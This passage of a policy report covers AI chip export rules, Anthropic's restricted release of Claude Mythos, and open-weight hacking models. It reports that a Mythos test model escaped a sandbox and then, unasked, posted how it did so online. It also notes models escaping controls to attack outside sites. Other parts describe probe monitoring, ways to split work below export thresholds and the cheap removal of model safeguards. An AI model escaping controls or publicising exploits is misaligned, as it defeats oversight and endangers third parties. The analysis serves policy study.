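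It is less clear whether the developers needed this hardware. DePue's rough estimate for V4-Flash is 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips for six to eight weeks. Measured by TPP, 1,500 B200s equal about 3,400 H100s, and DeepSeek probably already had tens of thousands of older chips. For a model of that size, the Blackwell chips probably saved time and left the older ones free for other work. K3 and V4 Pro each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months, so access to Blackwell chips may have mattered more for those models.

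### Megaspeed and what Nvidia knew

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and an official Nvidia partner, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS found that it had complicated ownership, and that some of its owners may have ties to China. In 2024, American authorities began investigating whether the company had diverted chips to China. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list a month later, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

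Seventeen months later, on 23 November 2026, the department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export bureau. Before the listing, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. The Chinese government calls the spying accusation groundless. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on the day of the listing.

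One of the six other companies is Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* said Apex had paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other firms to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and had taken some of their assets as security. The source called such arrangements common in the industry. But when a customer pays that much in advance and has a claim on the supplier's assets, renting chips differs little in practice from owning them.

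Megaspeed says it obeys American export controls, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Both statements could be true if the chips stayed in Southeast Asia while Alibaba used them remotely, at least as most of the industry understood the rules before November.

Chris McGuire, who once worked on export controls at the White House, sees a gap in the blacklisting of Megaspeed. The department did not apply the provision that extends American controls to foreign-made products, so chips made in Taiwan might still reach the company unless another rule covers them (HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026)). The new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand probably closes much of that gap.

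Huang acknowledged the smuggling before the Senate on 3 December but maintains that Nvidia has complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had asked whether Nvidia had really tried to find out if it was selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies".

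Nvidia could have obeyed the law without knowing who used its chips, because the old rules required little information about its customers' customers. It has since formed a committee to oversee compliance, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). It has also reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. These steps suggest Nvidia can act quickly once selling to a doubtful customer becomes a legal risk.

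### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the bureau collects comments. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets their role as a sign of disagreement within the government.

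Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Companies headquartered elsewhere also count if their ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. National Law Review (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, or 223 of the newer B300s, would exceed the limit. The limit is less than half of the computing power that the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence.

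The limit applies to the combined use of all such companies at a data centre. If ten Chinese customers use 100 H100s each, the centre is over the limit. Centres that pool their resources over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between two buildings. A customer from another country also counts if it trains models for a company from a listed country or supplies models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

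Exporters must now obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls each one. If the centre refuses or cannot answer, the bureau presumes the exporter knew about the forbidden use, unless the exporter can resolve the doubt before shipping. This gives exporters a strong reason to ask questions they could previously avoid.

The operator can also become liable. If it imported chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, the bureau treats this as a new transfer, which requires a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that exporters must warn their customers about this in advance. Data centres that already served such companies when the rule took effect must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue.

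The rule exempts computing power that a centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos to show a user. The exporter must report the arrangement to the bureau, and the system must not generate new content. The exemption spares online shops and social media companies, but it is hard to police because the same chips could train a language model overnight, and the bureau would learn of it only from the operator or an informant.

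Besides the licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. This requirement is meant to reduce smuggling. American-owned buyers in these five countries are exempt if their suppliers report each month what they shipped and to whom. According to The Vanguard USA, the bureau also threatened to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

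Nanos and colleagues relay reports of some quick effects: operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans for such projects on hold.

### What a customer can do below the limit

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip hours for V3 on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, so a customer at the limit could repeat the whole job in

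2,788,000 / (750 × 24) ≈ 155 days

Reaching 10^26 FLOP, at 40 percent of the chips' maximum speed, would take

10^26 / (750 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 3.4 × 10^8 seconds, or 10.7 years

The table adds some smaller jobs. The last two rows use the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters from the earlier examples.

| Job | With 750 H100s |
|---|---|
| Match the training compute of GPT-4 | 2.1 years |
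| Match the training compute of GLM-5 | 9 months |
| Repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 | 155 days |
| Train an existing model further on 100 million tokens | 3 minutes |
| Run copies that each write 50 tokens a second | 3,000 at once |

The threshold is therefore an obstacle to training at the frontier, but not to most of what a small malicious group would want to do. Such a group could download an open model, remove its refusals and run thousands of copies to look for software flaws without reaching the threshold. Like the Diffusion Rule's caps, the threshold becomes looser as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, then in about three years 750 H100s running for 155 days could train a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 FLOP today. If it falls tenfold a year, they could do so in about 17 months.

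The big Chinese developers, however, appear to use more chips than the limit allows. Financial Express mentions 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance's use, which is at least 108 times the limit. DePue's main estimate for V4-Flash is also several times the limit. His lowest estimate, 250 chips, would fall below it if they were B200s, so a patient developer with an efficient design might still train a useful model legally.

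### Renting from several providers

The limit applies to data centres, not customers, so a company could rent 750 H100s from each of four unrelated providers. If it could use all 3,000 for one job, it could repeat V3's training in 39 days. But connecting the four centres closely enough for a single training run would be difficult and would probably make them "linked data centres", which share one limit.

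Many other jobs can be split without such links. A developer can test a different training recipe at each site, or generate synthetic text at each site and send it back. It can then use the results to train a model on its own chips in China. Each provider would see a small customer within the limit, and would have no obvious way to learn about the other three providers unless someone compared their records.

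The bureau's reading of an older rule offers some protection here. It now says that, since 2023, exporters have needed a licence for chips going to a data centre where a company from a listed country uses more than half of the computing power. Because the test is the customer's share, the rule could cover a centre that rents 600 of its 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, even though 600 is below the new threshold. A customer who wants to spread its work across several providers therefore has to choose fairly large ones and use no more than half of the computing power at each.

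### Customers outside the rule

Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer comes from. A company from Switzerland or the Emirates can rent 10,000 H100s abroad, train a model on them and publish the weights, if it has no owner in a listed country and does not supply one. A criminal group in Europe that rents chips through an ordinary local company would not count towards the limit either. Other laws forbid dealing with sanctioned groups, but this rule's customer checks cover ownership, not intentions.

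The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, because chips there have never been exported. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in America and use them from abroad. They can also rent data centres there, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives the example of a deal between Tencent and Oracle.

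This looks like an obvious loophole if the aim is to limit Chinese computing power. For preventing misuse, it may be better for Chinese developers to rent chips in Virginia than in Malaysia, because American authorities can more easily demand records from a provider in the US or cut off a customer. They could also impose the safety conditions that the Gulf and H200 sales lack, but the rule does not include them.

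The rule may still reduce misuse by slowing the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models. How much it slows them depends on how much of their computing power they rent abroad and whether they can replace that power with smuggled or Chinese-made chips.

### Can the bureau regulate a service?

American export law covers goods, software and technology, but a company that rents out computing time sends its customer none of these. The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud services, which suggests it doubted that its powers already covered them.

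The new rule is meant to avoid this problem by regulating the chip instead of the service. The chip remains subject to American controls after its sale, and putting it to a forbidden use counts as a transfer. That argument seems strongest when an exporter knows at the time of sale who will use the chips. It is weaker against an operator in Malaysia that imported its chips legally years ago and now signs up a new customer. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether the bureau has authority for every part of the rule.

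The bureau's claim about 2023 is also likely to be contested. The bureau advises companies to report themselves if they broke the older rule under its current interpretation. Many of these companies had openly rented to Chinese customers, relying on the bureau's own guidance.

Congress could settle most of the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

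## Claude Mythos: holding a model back until safeguards exist

Chip rules are meant to prevent dangerous models from being trained. In April 2026 Anthropic had already trained one, Claude Mythos Preview, and decided it was too good at hacking to sell to the public. The company gave it to a little over fifty organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers got a similar tool. Under this approach, called staged access, a developer starts with a few vetted users and lets in more as its safeguards, or everybody's defences, improve. Less than five months later, anyone could download a Chinese model that built attacks on Chrome almost as often as Mythos Preview did.

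### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's staff got an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. They found that it could discover zero-days, flaws unknown to a program's developers, and turn many of them into working attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

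The tests are more informative than the examples in an announcement, because a company picks its best ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test using 50 groups of crashes that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 147. The testers gave Mythos Preview the browser's JavaScript engine without most of its usual surrounding protections. To succeed, the model had to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. It got five tries at each group, 250 in all.

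In a separate post, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. If the 181 came from the same 250 tries, the success rate was 72 percent. But almost every success used the same two bugs, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed both in the next version. A real attacker would also have to get past protections that the testers left out. With the two easy bugs removed, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. It exploited four different bugs in total, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

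Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 was smaller at finding flaws. In CyberGym, a public test with 1,507 tasks, a model must reproduce a known weakness in real software from a rough description. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83 percent of the tasks and Opus 4.6 on 67 percent. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirms that Anthropic worried most about the step after discovery. Mythos Preview could turn a flaw into a building block for an attack and then combine several blocks into a complete attack.

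Outsiders mostly agreed that the jump was real. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called it a step up in a field that was already moving quickly. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the British institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which Kimi K3 later completed once in ten tries. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten tries and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The model also solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level tasks; no model could solve any of them before April 2025.

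Claude Mythos failed a second simulation, of a site with industrial control equipment, because it got stuck in the office network before reaching the machinery. A later version completed the company network simulation six times in ten and the industrial one three times, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Nobody was defending either network.

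Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen public tests, most of them about building exploits, into one scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend.

Concern about biological weapons played little part in the decision to hold the model back. In its system card, Anthropic judges that the risk of a catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons would have stayed low even with a general release, though it is substantially uncertain about this.

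### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic announced the programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. Its eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They could use it to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, to test finished programs, and to attack their own systems as an exercise.

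Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. After the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and the fixes it could disclose.

The terms restricted who could use the model much more than what those users could ask of it. Anthropic watched their use with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag suspicious exchanges. The probes looked for three kinds of request:

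- work that almost never has an honest purpose, such as writing a computer worm
- risky work that professionals also do, such as developing an exploit
- routine security work that could still do harm, such as looking for vulnerabilities

For the Glasswing partners, a flag did not block the answer, because defenders need to do most of these things themselves. For a public release, Anthropic planned to block worm-writing and similar uses entirely, and exploit development in many or most cases.

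The main condition for a wider release was having safeguards that could detect and stop the most dangerous answers. Anthropic did not intend to ever sell Mythos Preview itself to the public. It planned to test the new safeguards first on a less capable Opus model, where a mistake would do less harm, and later release models of Mythos's class with the tested safeguards. Security professionals whose work the safeguards blocked could apply for an exemption.

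The group of partners then grew, and many of the new ones were companies or charities whose code other organisations, including governments, depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours software with a huge number of users. A firm that makes control software for a few hundred water plants might not qualify, although an attack on it could be worse than an attack on a popular app.

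On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger verification programme with three levels of access, all of which included Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview. Qualified security teams could now apply for the level that suited their work. By then GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month.

### Fable 5 and OpenAI's registered users

Anthropic launched its next generation of models on 9 June in two versions, with one system card for both. Claude Fable 5 was for ordinary customers and had safeguards switched on, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to approved users. AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* describes it as Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and says access is limited because its abilities in both fields could be misused. Biology had hardly mattered to the case for restriction in April.

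Splitting one generation this way addresses a common complaint about holding models back, that everybody loses the useful abilities along with the dangerous ones. Fable customers can still use it to write software or summarise contracts. People whose honest work looks like an attack lose out, as does anyone the filters misjudge.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes organisations register before they can use its best models for building exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Everyone else gets a filtered service. When the British and American institutes tested the leading American models in July, they had to switch off the public versions' safeguards to measure what the models could do. In August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic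 both compete with the companies that publish such models.

### The letter of 12 June

In a letter dated 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card, attributes the suspension to an export-control directive.

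Export law can reach this far because the United States treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even when both parties are in the same American office. The letter still went much further than the Diffusion Rule, which many people thought too strict but which let customers abroad use American models over the internet. As written, the June letter also covered a foreign engineer at an American Glasswing partner. Anthropic probably shut the service down completely, instead of sorting its users, because an online service usually has a customer's payment details but no proof of nationality.

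The reasons for the letter are disputed. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that the administration was still debating how to release the two models, and described the concerns as safety and national security. These are separate concerns, and a nationality test suits neither very well. If the concern was misuse, the rule would have blocked legitimate foreign users, such as a German hospital, but not American criminals. If the concern was that Chinese companies would copy the model through its answers, the rule had a clearer target, but it also shut out every ally.

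Anthropic restored Fable 5 with tighter safeguards on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Z.ai had published GLM-5.2, within four days of the letter, and Axios had relayed claims that it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working independently on long tasks. A company in Warsaw that lost Fable 5 on a Friday could have downloaded a strong Chinese replacement by the following Tuesday and removed any filters it had. That is an awkward result for a measure taken on security grounds, though nobody has shown that many customers did this.

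Staged access depends on the developer controlling the computers that run its models. Anthropic could turn off two of the world's most capable models because it had that control. A letter from the Commerce Department could not have had the same effect on GLM-5.2, or on an H200 already installed in Shenzhen.

### Control over a model and control over a chip

A developer that hosts a model can record each request, refuse it or send it to a person for review. A chip seller cannot see how its chips are used, because it is not connected to the machines, but it can refuse the next order. A developer has the least control after publishing a model's weights, because it can neither see how they are used nor refuse new users.

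| What the maker or seller can do | Hosted model | Chips after sale | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how someone uses it | Yes, request by request | Ordinarily no | No |
| Refuse one use and allow another | Yes, though filters make mistakes | No | Only through training that the user can undo |
| Cut off a bad user | At once | Can refuse further sales | No |
| Fix a safeguard that fails | For all users together | Has no safeguard on the models to fix | Only in the next model |
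| Withdraw it completely | Yes, as in June 2026 | Only if someone seizes the chips | No |

Rented chips fall somewhere in between. The operator of a data centre can disconnect a customer, but it usually knows only how much computing the customer does, not what it is for. Location checks of the kind that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would let the seller turn off a chip depending on where it is, but a chip can train a hacking model just as well in an approved place.

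The table makes hosted models look slightly easier to control than they are. A developer may choose not to monitor its users, and it can recognise an attack only if the request looks like one. Someone who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces may get past both filters and reviewers. But even poor monitoring leaves the developer with records to review and a way to cut off access, and it has neither when the weights are on someone else's computer.

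### Why the two policies seem inconsistent

In the spring of 2026, a small European bank could not buy Mythos Preview because the model might help someone break into computers. At the same time, the US government was approving sales of H200 chips to Chinese companies, some of which publish their models for anyone to download. If that ability is too dangerous for the bank to have, it seems odd to sell the chips for reproducing it to a company that would give it to everybody.

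Until June, the two decisions came from different people. Anthropic withheld the model, while Washington approved the chip sales to China and Nvidia made them. Anthropic's chief executive had loudly opposed those sales. Nvidia was on both sides, as a seller of chips to China and a Glasswing partner, but neither Anthropic nor Washington had to answer for the other's policy. After the letter of 12 June, the Commerce Department was responsible for both policies. It was barring an Australian from asking Fable 5 a question while its own export bureau licensed H200s for Tencent.

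There are three good replies. The first is that the buyer may be too far behind to train a comparable model. This is convincing for most countries. The known models from the Gulf are far behind Mythos Preview, and more chips would not quickly change that. For China, it looked fairly convincing as late as July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. The institutes concluded that K3 was significantly below the frontier. But GLM-5.3, released in August, reached that stage regularly, so a single release can make this reply outdated.

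Another reply is that buyers may restrict their own models, as some did in the autumn. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its newest Qwen flagship without publishing the weights. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in Hong Kong that models would reach a point where they could do harm, first in hacking and soon in biology.

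This is the most encouraging evidence in the case because companies with many chips chose, or were pushed, to release less. They did so after Beijing proposed its export rule, so the pressure probably mattered. How well this works depends on the method. A model that never learned to write exploits is much harder to misuse than one that learned how and was then trained to refuse, but anyone with the weights can try to teach it the missing skill. Of these steps, only keeping the weights private, as Alibaba did, is hard for outsiders to reverse.

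The remaining argument for the chip sales is that China would develop such models anyway. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 supports this, since the new sales can hardly have produced it. Few H200s had entered the mainland by August, and Z.ai is on a trade blacklist. But the same argument applies to withholding Mythos, since everyone, including Anthropic, expected others to catch up. Restricting chip exports and withholding a model both delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, and someone who values a few months of delay in one case needs a reason to dismiss it in the other.

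The two delays could add up. By the rough figures for the H200 sales, a strict American policy on selling and renting out chips would set a Chinese developer back three to six months more than a looser one. If that whole delay had applied to GLM-5.3, its weights would have come out between late November 2026 and late February 2027 instead of late August. The defenders' head start would have grown from under five months to about eight to eleven. The actual delay would probably have been shorter, since GLM-5.3 did not need a new base model.

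### How long the head start lasted

The answer depends on whether one counts from Mythos Preview to the next closed model or to the next one that anybody could download.

| 2026 | What happened | Days after the 7 April announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | British institute reports that GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 tries | 23 |
| Mid-June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2, roughly level with Mythos at finding known kinds of flaw | about 70 |
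| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3, which finished the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 tries | 100 |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3, nearly level at building attacks on Chrome | about 143 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview in barely three weeks. It finished the attack in two tries out of ten and Mythos Preview in three, which is too few tries to show a real difference. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 also beat Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking puzzles, and that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. By August the institutes had counted four publicly released closed models that had finished the same attack, the best of them in seven tries out of ten. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Mythos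 5 on the British test by July.

This mattered less for misuse than it might seem, because OpenAI could monitor and block its users as Anthropic could. But if OpenAI had chosen to sell an unfiltered model, Anthropic's restraint alone would have achieved little.

It is harder to say when the open models caught up, because they did so one skill at a time. SecureWorld, citing tests by the security company Semgrep among other evidence, puts GLM-5.2 in the same range as Mythos at detecting flaws. GLM-5.2 was far weaker at exploiting them. CAISI rated its overall hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, which Mythos Preview had surpassed, and it reached only step 11 of the 32-step attack on average. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview mainly for its skill with exploits, so June is too early a date for the end of the head start.

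GLM-5.3 is the better candidate. It succeeded in 12 percent of its 410 attempts at the Chrome test, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 14 percent of the same number. Chance alone would often produce that difference, so the test doesn't show which model is better. On the harder private test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 percent of the time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6 percent for Mythos Preview and zero for Kimi K3. Fasano and colleagues concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had "now arrived" in less careful hands. Anthropic had a commercial reason to say so, but it was also conceding that its head start was over.

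Fewer than five months is surprisingly short. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, and UK AISI found that open models trail the frontier by four to seven months. If both figures held, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after April, between March and June 2027. Z.ai's model came at least half a year earlier than that. The simplest explanation is that Mythos Preview was an early sign of faster progress everywhere, which fits how soon GPT-5.5 appeared. UK AISI had warned that its measured gap might not predict how soon open models would repeat the April jump.

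GLM-5.3 still trailed the newest restricted models. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by Z.ai's own account, GLM-5.3 scored 54 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78 percent on the Chrome test, which gives credit for partial progress. In a six-hour test of exploit building, GLM-5.3 finished 130 tasks and Mythos 5 finished 247. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attack scenarios in an assessment by Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 in a similar but not identical assessment.

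A rough calculation shows what such a lag is worth. The British institute measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can do, in hours of expert work. In February 2026 it estimated that this length doubled every 4.7 months. A defender whose model is some months ahead can then handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(lag / 4.7)

The factor is 1.8 for a lag of four months and 2.8 for seven months. So attackers using the best open model could manage tasks between about a third and just over half as long as defenders could with the best closed one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the February estimate, and if progress has stayed that fast, the same lag gives a larger factor. The lag helps a bank whose defenders have and use the better model. A company with no model and old software still faces attackers using whatever models they can download, and those models improve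 every few months.

Low prices also put defenders at a disadvantage. The British institute spent about $85 on one full attempt at the 32-step attack with Opus 4.6. It estimated that an attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At GLM-5.2's price, a model that succeeds once in ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did, would cost an attacker $460 per success if nobody notices the nine failures.

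### What defenders did with the time

Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Mozilla is the clearest example. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22 security bugs in one version of Firefox, and that Mythos then found 271 in a later one. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said just one such bug would have been "red-alert" in 2025, and that so many at once made people wonder whether keeping up was possible. Mozilla still thinks the tool favours defenders, and that ought to be true for software like a browser that updates itself every few weeks.

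After someone finds a flaw, the software's maintainers have to confirm it, write a fix, test it and persuade people to install it. To fix 10,000 flaws between 7 April and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, they would have had to fix about 70 a day. The OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws had patches before Anthropic announced them. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without telling attackers now. There is no public count of how many of the 10,000 were fixed by the end of August, which would be a better measure of the head start's value than the number found.

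Patches can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed. Anthropic found that the smaller version of GLM-5.3 could build a chained exploit from known bugs for about $20. Anyone who installs updates promptly is safer after a burst of patching, but a hospital that waits six months may be worse off than before, because the patch has revealed a flaw that nobody had noticed for years.

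Chinese developers contributed to the defence too. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it listed 2,436 vulnerabilities that the model had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. The Glasswing partners may well have found some of the same flaws. Even without Anthropic's programme, defenders would have got part of the benefit from an open model, but later and at the same time as the attackers.

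### Objections to withholding

The most obvious drawback is that some people who need protection do not get it. All eleven launch partners are based in the United States. Their software is used worldwide, so a repaired Linux kernel or a safer browser helps a clinic in Nairobi, but it does not fix the clinic's own badly configured network or software from a local firm that no Glasswing partner uses. Anthropic let open-source maintainers apply for access, and Fable 5 later gave everyone a filtered version, but until October many small security teams had to choose between weaker American models and open Chinese ones. The June letter made this worse, because foreign customers learned that they could lose even the filtered version overnight.

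Withholding a model also leaves a great deal to one company's judgement. Anthropic has a written policy on when a model needs stronger protection, but it wrote in its system card that the restriction was its own decision and not required by that policy. It also picked the partners, set the price and wrote the tests that justified the decision. A model too dangerous to sell to the public is good publicity for its maker, and several of the partners are large companies that any AI developer would like as customers. The results from the British institute and Epoch AI are the best evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic exaggerated, but they cannot rule out that another company, or Anthropic under different management, would decide otherwise. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such programmes.

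Anthropic kept the restriction even after GLM-5.3, a roughly equal model, became public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still warns of the risks of making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available. Those risks are now a weak reason to withhold the old Mythos Preview, but a much better reason to withhold Mythos 5.2, which is well ahead of any model an attacker can download.

Restricting access does not fully contain a model either. More than fifty organisations, many with thousands of employees, had access from the first day, and Anthropic had chosen not to block their requests. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic blamed on Chinese companies in February show how far outsiders will go to use a service that excludes them. Models can also escape controls themselves. In one test, an early version of Mythos Preview broke out of a sealed computer, as its testers had told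 it to, and then, without being asked, posted details of how it had done so on public websites. Over the summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported incidents in which their models had escaped security controls and attacked other organisations' sites.

These leaks are still easier to contain than a leak of weights. Anthropic can close a fraudulent account once it detects it, and the user keeps only the answers. In the sandbox test, the model never came close to reaching its own weights, which Anthropic keeps on separate machines with stronger security. Someone who stole the weights would have everything the restriction was meant to protect, and would need no more than a few servers to run the model.

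## Small groups with few chips

Criminals and terrorists do not train frontier models, so wider chip exports help them mainly when a company with thousands of chips publishes a model's weights. A small group then needs only enough chips to run or alter the model.

### The cost of running an open model

Beam, an American open-weight model from November 2026, has 501.3 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The chips normally have to hold all the weights in memory, including those a given token does not use. Stored as 8-bit numbers, Beam's weights take up 501 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640, which is enough to hold the weights and leaves some room for the text the model is working on. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and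 Rogoyski. Even stored as 4-bit numbers, its weights would take up 1,400 gigabytes and need three such servers.

At $2 per chip hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, renting the server for Beam costs $384 a day, or about $11,500 a month. Renting the server for K3 costs three times as much. Buying the Beam server would cost roughly $300,000 at the grey-market price of about $37,000 per chip. A criminal gang could afford any of these, and one person with savings could rent the Beam server for a week.

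A server can also run many copies at once, because they share one set of weights. On the earlier assumptions, an H100 generates text at 4 percent of its maximum speed, and each copy writes 50 tokens a second. The number of copies of Beam is then

copies = chips × (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.04) / (2 × 23.4 × 10^9 × 50) ≈ 17 × chips

| H100s | Copies of Beam | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 135 | $384 |
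| 80 | 1,350 | $3,840 |
| 750 | 12,700 | $36,000 |
| 10,000 | 169,000 | $480,000 |

These numbers are probably too high, since every copy needs memory for its own text, but they do grow in proportion to the chips.

Wider exports could make chips cheaper to rent. If the price halved, the user of a single server would save $192 a day, which is unlikely to decide whether an attack happens. No existing export rule is meant to stop a customer this small, and even the November rule's threshold is about 750 chips. For a small group, exports can mostly change which models are available to download, and when.

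### How far an attacker can push an open model

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes tests in which her team easily and cheaply removed the safeguards of open models with abilities comparable to those of frontier models. An attacker could also train a model to be better at harmful work. OpenAI tried this on its own gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights in August 2025.

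*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical skilled attacker who has a seven-figure budget for chip time but could not train such a model from scratch. At $2 an hour each, $1 million rents about 690 H100s for a month, so even this attacker could stay below the November threshold.

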